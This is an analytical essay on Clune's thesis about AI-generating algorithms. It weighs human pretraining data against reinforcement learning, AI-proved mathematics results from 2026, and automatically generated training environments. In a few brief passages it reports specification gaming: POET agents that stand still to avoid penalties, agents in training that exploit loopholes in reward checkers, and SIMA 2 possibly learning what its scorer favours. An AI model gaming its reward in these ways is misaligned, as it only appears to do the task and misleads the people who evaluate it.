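| Imitation of online video, then of videos about the early game | The agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The best agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes and collected diamonds in almost 20%. People with the same goal and time limit managed 57% and 15%, although they made a diamond pickaxe more often than the agent, in 12% of episodes. The agent's reinforcement learning covered about 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of play. This training also needed a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained agent's behaviour. Without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, probably because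 the agent forgot skills it had learned from the videos before it could use them.

The human labels were a small part of the cost. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough to train the labeller. The other 70,000 hours were already online. The experiment supports Clune's picture well, because imitation brought the agent to a point where trial and error could work, and trial and error then took it beyond what it could do by imitation.

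It does not show how large the speed-up is, because the agent that started from random weights made little or no progress. Clune later said that without pretraining, even a computer the size of a planet probably wouldn't have solved the task. If he is right, pretraining was a requirement in this case, at least for that method of learning, which is hard to reconcile with calling human data optional.

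Later work suggests that the need for human data depends a good deal on the learning method and the game's controls. In 2023, Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented DreamerV3, an agent that collected diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. It learned a model of the game and practised inside it. But they also made the game easier to explore by letting the agent craft an item with a single action and making blocks break faster. These hand-made changes removed some of the obstacles that Clune's team had overcome with videos.

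### Pretraining as crude evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "crappy evolution". In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that animals are born with a lot built in. A zebra, for example, can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Researchers do not know how to rerun the evolution that produced those abilities, but they can train a network to imitate documents from the internet. This also builds a lot into the network, which gives researchers a starting point for reinforcement learning.

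Karpathy tried to do without that starting point. At OpenAI, before language models, he worked on agents that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks this was far too early, because an agent that presses keys at random gets rewards too rarely to learn. Current agents that use computers are built on language models.

Patel reasonably objected that evolution doesn't give an animal much knowledge. A genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution found something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge during a lifetime. Pretraining instead puts knowledge directly into a model. In the terms of Clune's thesis, evolution is an outer loop, and copying the results of human learning might seem to skip it.

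Karpathy agreed that this was a fair point, but replied that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning and problem-solving. He would like to keep the machinery, which he calls the "cognitive core", and remove some of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely too much on what they remember and do badly when they have to go beyond it. On this view, human data is both a speed-up and a limit, because the machinery helps the model while some of the stored knowledge holds it back. Whether anyone can separate the two is an open question.

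### How much computation human data might save

If pretraining replaces evolution, we can estimate how much computation it saves by comparing the two. Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation in evolution in her 2020 report on biological anchors for AI forecasting. She multiplied the computation in all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment, about $10^{25}$ operations per second, by the time since nervous systems appeared, about $10^{16}$ seconds, and got $10^{41}$ operations.

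For a language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. The largest K2-Horizon model uses about 23 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

$$6\times(2.3\times10^{10})\times(1.51\times10^{13})\approx 2\times10^{24}$$

operations. The largest runs are much bigger, but the leading companies rarely publish the numbers. Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about $5\times10^{26}$. Allowing ten times as much for the largest runs of 2026 gives $5\times10^{27}$, which is a guess. On these figures evolution used about $2\times10^{13}$ times as much computation, or twenty trillion times.

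I would not take this ratio as the size of the speed-up. The estimate for evolution is extremely uncertain. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ operations per second, sustained for a year, or about $3\times10^{38}$ to $3\times10^{51}$ operations in total. Most of the nervous systems in such counts belong to worms and other tiny animals, and an engineer could presumably leave most of them out. On the other hand, the counts do not include the computation an AI-GA would need to simulate the world around those animals.

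The two processes also had different results: evolution produced people, while no language model is yet general AI by Clune's measure. Human data doesn't explain the whole gap in efficiency, either. Gradient descent finds improvements far more efficiently than random mutation does, and would do so even in an AI-GA that never saw a human sentence. A fair test would compare the same AI-GA with and without human data, and Video PreTraining is only a small-scale version of that test.

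The people who wrote the training text had brains that evolution produced, so in a sense the text already contains evolution's work, and one could count evolution's computation as part of what a language model needed. This doesn't affect which of the two paths succeeds first, because the text exists and evolution doesn't have to be repeated. It matters more to the claim that an AI-GA could do without human data, since such a system would have to use computation to produce some substitute.

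The ratio still gives a rough idea of how much time a speed-up might save. If the computation in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold every year, a thousandfold speed-up would save about five years and a twenty-trillion-fold speed-up about 22 years, although limits on money and electricity would surely stop the growth before then. Clune guessed in 2023 that using models like GPT might let AI-GAs succeed "maybe even decades" sooner, which would require a very large but not absurd speed-up.

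### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that human data gave language models their wide range. But they argue that imitation alone can reproduce human abilities and probably cannot exceed them in many important subjects. They give several reasons, some of which have held up better than others.

One reason to see human data as a limit is that it is running out. Silver and Sutton wrote in April 2025 that developers had used, or soon would use, most of the high-quality text that could still improve a strong model. Developers have since added to the supply with synthetic text, as the K2-Horizon team did. Silver and Sutton expected this use of synthetic data, but thought that data from any fixed method would soon be too easy for an improving model.

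The source of the reward can also limit what a system learns. If a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, the system cannot learn to prefer a strategy that the person underrates. Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from the consequences of the system's actions. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of from an expert's opinion of its advice.

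Their most interesting argument is that a system that only imitates people would inherit whatever mistakes we are making now. A system that learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by testing ideas against the world, which a system that only imitates people cannot do.

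Silver and Sutton are closer to Clune than this may suggest. Their main example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton also expect that a small amount of human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning. They differ from Clune mostly in emphasis, since he too thinks that human data will not be enough.

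Silver also raises an objection that has little to do with performance. In a talk at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, reported by Physics World, he argued that supplying AI with what people already know leaves open the deeper question of how a machine can learn to solve problems by itself. Someone could agree and still think human data is the fastest way to a useful system. Clune's programme aims both to build general AI and to find out how intelligence can arise, and human data helps much more with the first aim.

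### AlphaGo Zero and the limits of Go as a guide

People usually cite AlphaGo Zero as the precedent. The original AlphaGo began by imitating games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself, and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A year later, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games, had beaten that version 100 games to none after three days of training.

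They also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. It was better at predicting what professionals would play, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. So in Go, human data was a speed-up for the first few hours and a limit soon afterwards. A successor, AlphaZero, found new strategies in chess and Go that human players took up.

Go, however, is a very favourable case for learning without human data. Its rules provide a complete simulator and always determine who won. Self-play also gives a beginner an ideal opponent and lets it learn from the start, because two random players will still finish a game and one of them will win. Minecraft played with a mouse and keyboard has nothing like this, which is why the agent with random weights made no progress. Writing a good legal brief or running a laboratory is even less like Go, because the reward itself is hard to define.

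Silver and Sutton concede much of this. They write that agents like AlphaZero did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data was an appealing way around the difficulty. They expect agents to do better now that they can act on computers and in the world, where there are many more signals to learn from. They may well be right, but AlphaGo Zero's results can't show that, and these newer agents all begin with a language model.

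### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining put in, then human data is a limit even for models that learn from rewards. Researchers argued about this a lot in 2025, and much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. For a model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt,

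$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A high pass@256 with a low pass@1 means the model can find the answer but rarely does on a single attempt.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. So the base model could sometimes solve problems that the trained model no longer could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models better at picking good solutions they could already produce.

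*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Rewarding one Qwen model at random raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something the model already had. But the effect was mostly absent in other model families, which suggests that it depends on Qwen's pretraining.

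Pass@k can mislead here, because a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning as well as the answer. By this measure, the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead on competition problems however many attempts were allowed.

There is also direct evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model on a wide range of tasks for more than 2,000 steps, much longer than was usual. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model failed at in every attempt. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues used invented functions that change strings of letters, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. They first taught the model each function separately.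 Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle longer combinations, whereas imitating correct answers to the same problems did not. The model had learned to combine skills it already had from earlier training.

I think how reinforcement learning works explains most of the conflict. Methods like GRPO compare the answers in a group, so if every answer is wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. In groups of eight, about one group in 13 contains a correct answer if each answer has a 1% chance of being right, but only about one in 125,000 does if the chance is one in a million. Pretraining therefore determines which problems a model can begin to learn from. Learning to solve those lets it learn from slightly harder ones, so a long run on well-chosen problems can take the model far beyond its initial abilities.

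Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found this pattern in a controlled study with artificial reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning produced real gains when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were at the edge of what the model could do. If the problems were too easy, it only made the model more reliable. The Minecraft agent fits this pattern. Starting from general video, it almost never smelted iron by chance, so it never learned to. After a little more imitation training, it smelted iron often enough to learn the skill through reinforcement learning.

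This evidence suggests that human data sets the starting point and is a limit only if nobody supplies the intermediate steps. Clune's third pillar is meant to supply them.

### Open problems that AI solved in 2026

Clune made the dispute testable in March 2023. He said a model trained only on human data is unlikely to know how to cure cancer, because people don't know, and that it would probably have to choose experiments and learn from them, as a scientist does. The same reasoning should apply to any problem people have failed to solve, and in 2026 AI solved a great many such problems in mathematics.

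An early case was the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among $n$ points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had found better arrangements, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some fixed $\delta$ above zero and infinitely many values of $n$. The proof used ideas that number theorists knew well, but nobody had expected them to matter in this part of geometry.

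This looks like something a system trained on a very wide range of human mathematics would be good at. The pieces were all in the literature, and the model combined them. But the literature was also misleading, since the prevailing view was wrong.

The Unique Games Conjecture is harder to describe this way. It concerns puzzles with many variables, each of which takes one of $k$ colours, and constraints that each link two variables. Once you choose a colour for one variable, a constraint allows exactly one colour for the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by picking a colour for one variable and following the consequences. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes extremely hard once a few constraints have to fail: for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where a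 share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold from one where at most $\delta$ can.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics, including a proof that came with a computer-checked version. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those researchers in the field had used, and that there was a lot to learn from it. She also found it horribly written and could follow it only with help from another AI model. Her description counts against the idea that the model just rearranged known pieces, though she was writing within a day of the release, and Aaronson noted that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs.

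People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. The model could build on decades of human work, and may have solved some problems only a few years before people would have.

Other results went against what experts expected. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its quantum bits if it had the right classical function to consult. The answer is yes, and Aaronson writes that most people in the field had expected the opposite. Such results would be surprising if models trained on human text simply inherited human opinion, as Silver and Sutton's historical argument suggests. In mathematics, however, a system can check its own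 reasoning, so it can correct an inherited belief without contact with the physical world.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The result means that the permanent of a matrix, which is closely related to the determinant, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the matrix's size.

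### What is known about how those models were trained

These proofs show that a system built on human data can go beyond what people know. Clune claimed only that a model trained on nothing but human data can't. Whether the proofs count against his claim depends on whether these models were trained on anything else.

OpenAI has said little about how it trained its new internal model. Training began on August 28, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By September 21 the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. An average result in the October release took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.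 These facts concern how OpenAI used the model, but the October announcement does not describe the training data, the rewards or the amount of reinforcement learning.

Judging by the dates, the training that OpenAI began on August 28 may have been a later stage, starting from an existing model, and later stages usually include reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had settled whether smooth fluid motion can break down, a question with a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account, in which agents reached the answer on September 5 after about 88 hours. The model was therefore at work within about five days of the start of its training. Pretraining a frontier model from scratch that quickly seems unlikely, because the much smaller Olmo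 3 needed about 47 days on its own cluster.

There is better evidence about an earlier model, an experimental OpenAI system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. When Scientific American asked how the team had trained it, the researcher Alexander Wei described reinforcement learning, and his colleague Sheryl Hsu said that letting the model think for hours had given surprising gains. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the model a "next-word prediction machine", in a post that Willison quotes, but he was describing how it writes its answers, without tools, so the phrase does not show that imitation was enough. The model behind the unit distance proof was also a general-purpose reasoning model, which OpenAI had not trained specifically for mathematics.

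So the most likely account is that these models combined human text with a lot of reinforcement learning and long thinking. If so, the proofs fit both what Clune said in 2023 and Silver and Sutton's view that imitation alone would not be enough. They are not strong evidence for either, because nobody outside the companies can say what the same models would have done without reinforcement learning. A model that only imitated human text might also have proved some of these theorems if given as much time to think.

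For Navier–Stokes, it is also unclear what the human data contained. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. According to his statement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. When he asked again whether it had trained on their sessions, he got no answer. This does not show that it had, but if it had, the result would be weaker evidence of how far a model can go beyond its data.

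Clune's own example remains untested. A mathematician can in principle reach a proof by thought alone, and a model can make thousands of attempts and find its mistakes on a computer. But whether a drug shrinks a tumour depends on facts about the body that perhaps nobody has recorded and that reasoning alone can't establish. For problems like that, a model would need the experiments that Clune had in mind, and the time cells take to grow would limit how fast those could be done.

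## Whether training environments are now generated automatically

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond human data only as long as the model keeps getting problems it can almost solve. Under Clune's third pillar, an algorithm would supply these problems, though he left open what to reward the algorithm for.

### POET's filter

POET, his own first attempt, got by with a filter instead of a goal. An agent on one of its obstacle courses earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. Reaching the far end with a score of at least 230 counts as solving the course. An agent must score 200 before POET may copy its course, and POET keeps an altered copy $E$ only if the agent $\theta$ that would start there satisfies

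$$50 \le E(\theta) \le 300$$

where $E(\theta)$ is the agent's score. Below 50 the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 there is little left to learn. POET also gives priority to courses that differ from those it already has.

The researchers tested POET by training new agents from scratch on courses it had invented and solved. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) reports the best score from five attempts at each of three courses, which was 17.9 on a course with gaps, 39.6 on one with rough ground and 13.6 on one with stumps. These agents learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. A stronger alternative method trained agents on courses that grew steadily harder, from flat ground towards the target, with as much computation as POET had used. It often solved the easier targets but fell well short of the harder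 ones. Moving agents between courses was essential to POET, which solved none of the courses in the hardest category without these transfers.

POET found useful intermediate steps that a planned sequence of lessons missed, but all of them were obstacle courses. Each number it uses to describe a course has a maximum, so a long enough run can "max out" the difficulty. The robot's body and the reward for moving forward never change. A follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), could generate far more varied terrain, but the agent still only had to walk across it.

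### Darwin Complete generators

Clune calls a generator without such limits "Darwin Complete", meaning it can create any possible learning environment. He modelled the term on "Turing complete", which describes a system that can run any computation. A Darwin Complete generator could produce obstacle courses, chess, mathematics lessons, a society of other agents, and every environment in which life evolved.

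Clune's early candidate was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that produces training data for a second network. He reported that a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits four times faster from images made by one such network than from real images. A person would not recognise the generated images as digits. But the researchers had set digit recognition as the target in advance, and Clune did not expect fixed targets to lead to general AI.

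A more expressive generator also makes it harder to choose environments, since most of the worlds it could produce are useless. Clune suggested rewarding a new environment if agents trained elsewhere master it faster than beginners do but still have something to learn there. The first condition favours worlds that share some structure with earlier ones. He expected the idea to need a lot of work. One weakness is that both conditions would allow an endless series of nearly identical tasks. An agent that can collect six pieces of wood, for example, will probably learn to collect seven faster than a beginner would, and it may still improve a little by practising.

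### A language model as the judge of what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2023) proposed asking a language model which tasks are worth learning. They argued that agents can exploit formulas for novelty or curiosity, whereas a language model has already picked up a sense of what is interesting from human writing.

OMNI starts from learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. It then reduces the weight of tasks that the language model finds boring. Slightly simplified, the probability of practising task $i$ is

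$$P(i)=\frac{m_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j m_j\,\ell_j},\qquad m_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the model finds task } i \text{ interesting}\\ 0.001 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the learning progress on the task.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 interesting tasks and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 impossible ones. If learning progress were equal on all 105 achievable tasks, the interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without the judge and over 99% with a perfect judge. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

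| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Achievable tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By learning progress and the judge | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The judge helped a great deal, and the agent even learned more of the boring tasks with it than without it. A perfect judge, which used the researchers' own labels, did hardly any better than GPT-3. But the experiment can establish only a limited amount, because people had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and the prompt gave GPT-3 examples of such choices. GPT-3 reproduced a distinction that people had drawn, and nobody knows whether the tasks people find interesting are the ones that lead to general intelligence.

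Crafter also had a fixed list of tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), another project with Clune, runs a loop in which language models write the environments as computer code.

1. A language model reads descriptions of similar tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn, and proposes a new one.
2. A language model writes the world, the rules for how it changes, the reward and a separate test of success. If the code doesn't run, the model gets up to five chances to repair it.
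3. A second judgement compares the task with its closest predecessors and discards it if it is uninteresting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from an agent that solved a similar one. If it fails, the model can make the task easier.

In one run, agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then created a task that combined the two, and an agent learned that as well. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system created later platform tasks that didn't involve pushing. Agents in this run learned 16 tasks and failed at six.

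Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version that had no archive of earlier tasks and another that had no interestingness judge. The full system did significantly better than both on two measures. The first counts new tasks that agents solved and a language model rated interesting, which puts the version without the judge at a disadvantage. The second, which is fairer, places each task on a map according to its description and code, then counts how much of the map the tasks cover. The full system covered more, but in those runs the researchers assumed that agents could solve every task.

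The automatic test of success is also a weak point. Fifty people checked its results and agreed with 72.7% of them, so the archive may contain a fair number of tasks that no agent has really learned.

OMNI-EPIC writes its environments in Python, which is Turing complete, so in principle it could create any that a computer can simulate. But Faldor and colleagues restricted it to one physics simulator, and they say it is not yet Darwin Complete. Each agent also specialized in one task, so the experiment shows that a language model can invent a varied curriculum but gives no evidence that the curriculum makes an agent more general.

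### SIMA 2 in worlds made by Genie 3

A neural network can also replace the simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model, meaning it predicts what happens next in a world after each action. It generates a scene from a description or a starting picture, and a person or an agent can explore that scene with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025), which Clune co-authored, describes an agent learning in these scenes. It cites Clune's 2019 essay for the idea of learning in a Darwin Complete space of environments, and calls its experiment the first preliminary working example of that idea.

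SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games. Two other Gemini models help it improve without new human demonstrations. One sets a task based on the current scene. The other scores a video of SIMA 2's attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts.

The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds, it passed the success threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. When Gemini also set the tasks, the agent learned enough to build a shelter within an hour of play, getting much further into the game than the original SIMA 2.

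In the Genie 3 experiment, the team trained the agent in city scenes and tested it in natural ones. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more. The agent also improved on most tasks in the natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

Gemini supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so part of the improvement could come from the agent learning what Gemini scores highly. The shelter in ASKA is better evidence, because building one requires real progress in the game. In the Genie 3 experiment, unlike in POET, the agent's progress did not determine which world would be generated next, because the team had divided the worlds into training and test sets beforehand.

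People contributed a lot before any self-improvement began. Most of SIMA 2's gameplay data came from recordings of people playing games that Google had licensed. Contractors suggested most of the tasks for its earlier reinforcement learning, and staff wrote programs that detected success by reading text on the screen. The team also used human preferences between pairs of attempts to calibrate Gemini's scoring. Without the gameplay training, Gemini Pro succeeded at only 7.0% of tasks in the training games, and the smaller Flash-Lite at 3.2%. Genie also depends on human material, since its first version learned from internet videos of people playing games.

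### Language models that set their own problems

For a language model, an environment can be as simple as a problem and a way of checking the answer. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to set problems and to solve them. Every problem concerns a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The model sees two of these, or some example inputs and outputs, and must work out what is missing. Running the program in Python shows whether the problem is valid and whether the answer is right.

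The model also earns a reward for the problems it sets. If $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts that succeed, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A problem scores 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts and 0.5 if the model solves it half the time. Impossible and trivial problems score zero. This is close to POET's filter, but it also favors the hardest problems that the model can still sometimes solve.

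Although the problems were all about code, the method raised the average mathematics score of one 7-billion-parameter model by 10.9 points and that of a version specialised in code by 15.2. The best result across mathematics and code was 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. Zhao and colleagues' term "zero data" applies only to the later training, since the models had already been pretrained on human text and code. People also chose the three kinds of problem, which confine the model to short programs much as POET's encoding confined POET to obstacle courses.

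In experiments reported in *Survive or Collapse* (2026), researchers removed the check that decides which generated problems enter training, and performance collapsed and did not recover, whatever reward they used. The same happened in a tiny artificial language that the model could not have met in pretraining, so quirks of Python did not cause the collapse. Self-generated training therefore depends heavily on a reliable check, which most subjects lack. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most of this work stays with code and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer. It tries to extend self-play to detecting false statements in a model's output, using another model to generate the examples.

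Other researchers have moved from single problems to longer tasks. *SPADE* (2026) applies self-play to synthetic environments that run as programs, and notes that related methods rely on outside data to varying degrees. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) has a model explore a software environment, set itself tasks there and generate ways to verify them. On AppWorld, a hand-built collection of simulated everyday apps, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 59.67% of the test tasks, compared with 62.65% after training on human-written tasks. The gap was larger in other settings, but the method beat earlier forms of self-play in all three environments. It also worked well as a first stage before training on the human-written tasks. Models can therefore write useful tasks for an existing environment, but the harder job of creating the environment remains.

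### Learning from programs without human text

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, September 2026) comes much closer to what Clune originally had in mind. It starts with two Transformers, a generator and a learner, both with random weights. The generator writes short programs for a very simple universal computer, which can in principle run any computation. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict the next byte, as a language model predicts the next token.

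The researchers had to decide what to reward the generator for, which is the question that Clune left open. Rewarding it for sequences that the learner finds difficult would fail, because random bytes are as difficult as possible and teach nothing. They settled on

$$r_i=\Big|\big\langle \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal L(y_i;\theta_e),\; P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of program $i$, $\theta_e$ is the learner's weights in round $e$, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ is its weights halfway to that round. $P_e$ rescales each weight's contribution using information from the optimizer. The gradient on the left shows how the program's output would change the learner, and the difference on the right shows how the learner has been changing. The reward is high when the two align. A sequence the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and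 noise pushes the weights in unrelated directions, so both receive little reward.

This closely resembles what Clune suggested in 2019. He wanted environments in which earlier learning helps and something remains to be learned, and the formula rewards programs that extend what the learner has recently been learning. But people found the formula, after trying several others at small scale.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. Its predictions improved steadily as the computation used for self-play increased. They improved much more slowly when the training programs came from a fixed distribution instead of a generator that adapted to the learner. The learner also developed in-context learning, so this ability can arise without human text if something else supplies a wide enough range of patterns.

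The improvement on real data followed the curve

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the prediction error, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. For most kinds of data, $\alpha$ was comparable to the values found when models train directly on natural data. This concerns the rate of improvement and does not mean that the learner predicts English as well as a language model does. It has no way of knowing who wrote *Hamlet* or what a word refers to, because no program it trained on contains such facts. The experiment was small too, with at most 34 billion tokens per run, less than 1% of what Olmo 3's pretraining used. Natural data also had a minor part, since the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

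The universal computer provides as wide a space of programs as Clune's thesis could require. But the learner cannot act on the sequences it observes, so it gets no practice at exploring or carrying out a plan. Nobody has yet shown that a generator starting from random weights can produce rich interactive worlds.

### The trade in hand-built environments

Meanwhile, companies that train the leading models have been paying people to build environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Start-ups such as Mechanize employ engineers to make them. A typical product might be a working copy of office software, with a set of tasks and a program that checks whether an agent has completed them. The checker needs particular care because an agent in training will exploit loopholes that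 earn a reward.

Such spending suggests that automatic generation was not good enough to replace this work in 2025. But a hand-made environment costs far more than a generated one, so a company could spend most of its budget on hand-made environments and still generate most of its training tasks automatically.

DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model gives a rare breakdown of the roughly 85,000 tasks the company used to train the model as an agent. About 50,000 were search questions that models had written, to be answered with real search tools. About 30,000 were coding tasks taken from existing material. The remaining 4,400 or so belonged to 1,827 environments that an AI agent had built. For each environment, the agent collected data, wrote tools for using it, and then created tasks and code to check the answers, making the tasks gradually harder.

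By these figures, models wrote about 64% of the tasks, but only about 5% of the tasks took place in environments made by a model. One company's training mix may not be typical, and the count doesn't measure how much each kind of task contributed. Still, the split is consistent with the research, in which writing tasks has proved easier to automate than making environments.

The leading American companies do not publish comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether people were still building most of their environments in late 2026. *Explorer-Zero*, from October 2026, suggests that generated tasks had come close to human-written ones in at least one setting. Its best-known test takes place in a hand-built world, so the paper gives no reason to think that such worlds had become unnecessary.

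### How much of the pillar is automated

An environment consists of a world, a task and some test of success, and algorithms have taken over these parts to different degrees.

| System | World | Tasks | Test of success | Human data used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POET | Generated within a hand-built encoding | One fixed goal | Written by people | None |
| OMNI-EPIC | Code from a language model, in a hand-built simulator | Set by a language model | Code from a language model | Text behind the language model |
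| SIMA 2 with Genie 3 | Generated by a neural network | Mostly navigation, in scenes divided beforehand | Gemini, calibrated on human preferences | Text, video and gameplay |
| Absolute Zero | Python | Set by the model, in three fixed forms | Python | Text and code from pretraining |
| Cowsik and colleagues' self-play | Programs from a generator | Always to predict the next byte | The actual next byte | None, except to choose settings |

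Choosing and writing tasks is the most automated part of making training environments, at least where a program can check the result. Generating worlds is partly automated, but the most varied interactive worlds come from models trained on human recordings. Automatic tests of success remain the weakest part outside code, mathematics and games. People still set the generator's objective, either directly through a formula or indirectly through a language model that has learned human taste.

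Only two systems in the table did without human data. POET generated only obstacle courses, and the learner in the self-play of Cowsik and colleagues cannot take actions. Every system with varied interactive tasks relies on a pretrained model, and therefore on Clune's fourth pillar. This dependence is practical, and the self-play result is a reason to doubt that it is permanent. But so far the third pillar has advanced mainly by using human knowledge of which problems are worth solving.

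In 2019, the pillar consisted of little more than obstacle courses, so this is a large advance for Clune's programme. But it is much weaker evidence that automatic generation explains the success of language models, which first became capable through pretraining on human-written text. Stronger evidence would be a leading model whose abilities came mostly from environments that a generator chose based on the model's progress, but no developer has publicly reported such a model.

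## Whether AI systems that design AI systems fulfil the thesis

Architectures, learning rules and training environments are all written as code, so an AI agent that programs well could work on all three pillars at once. Since 2025 researchers have built agents that rewrite their own programs or improve the code that trains other models, and the leading AI companies use agents in their own research. Much like human researchers, these agents propose a change, run an experiment and keep the change if it helps. Such an agent might be an AI-GA, or it might be following the manual path in place of people.

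### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

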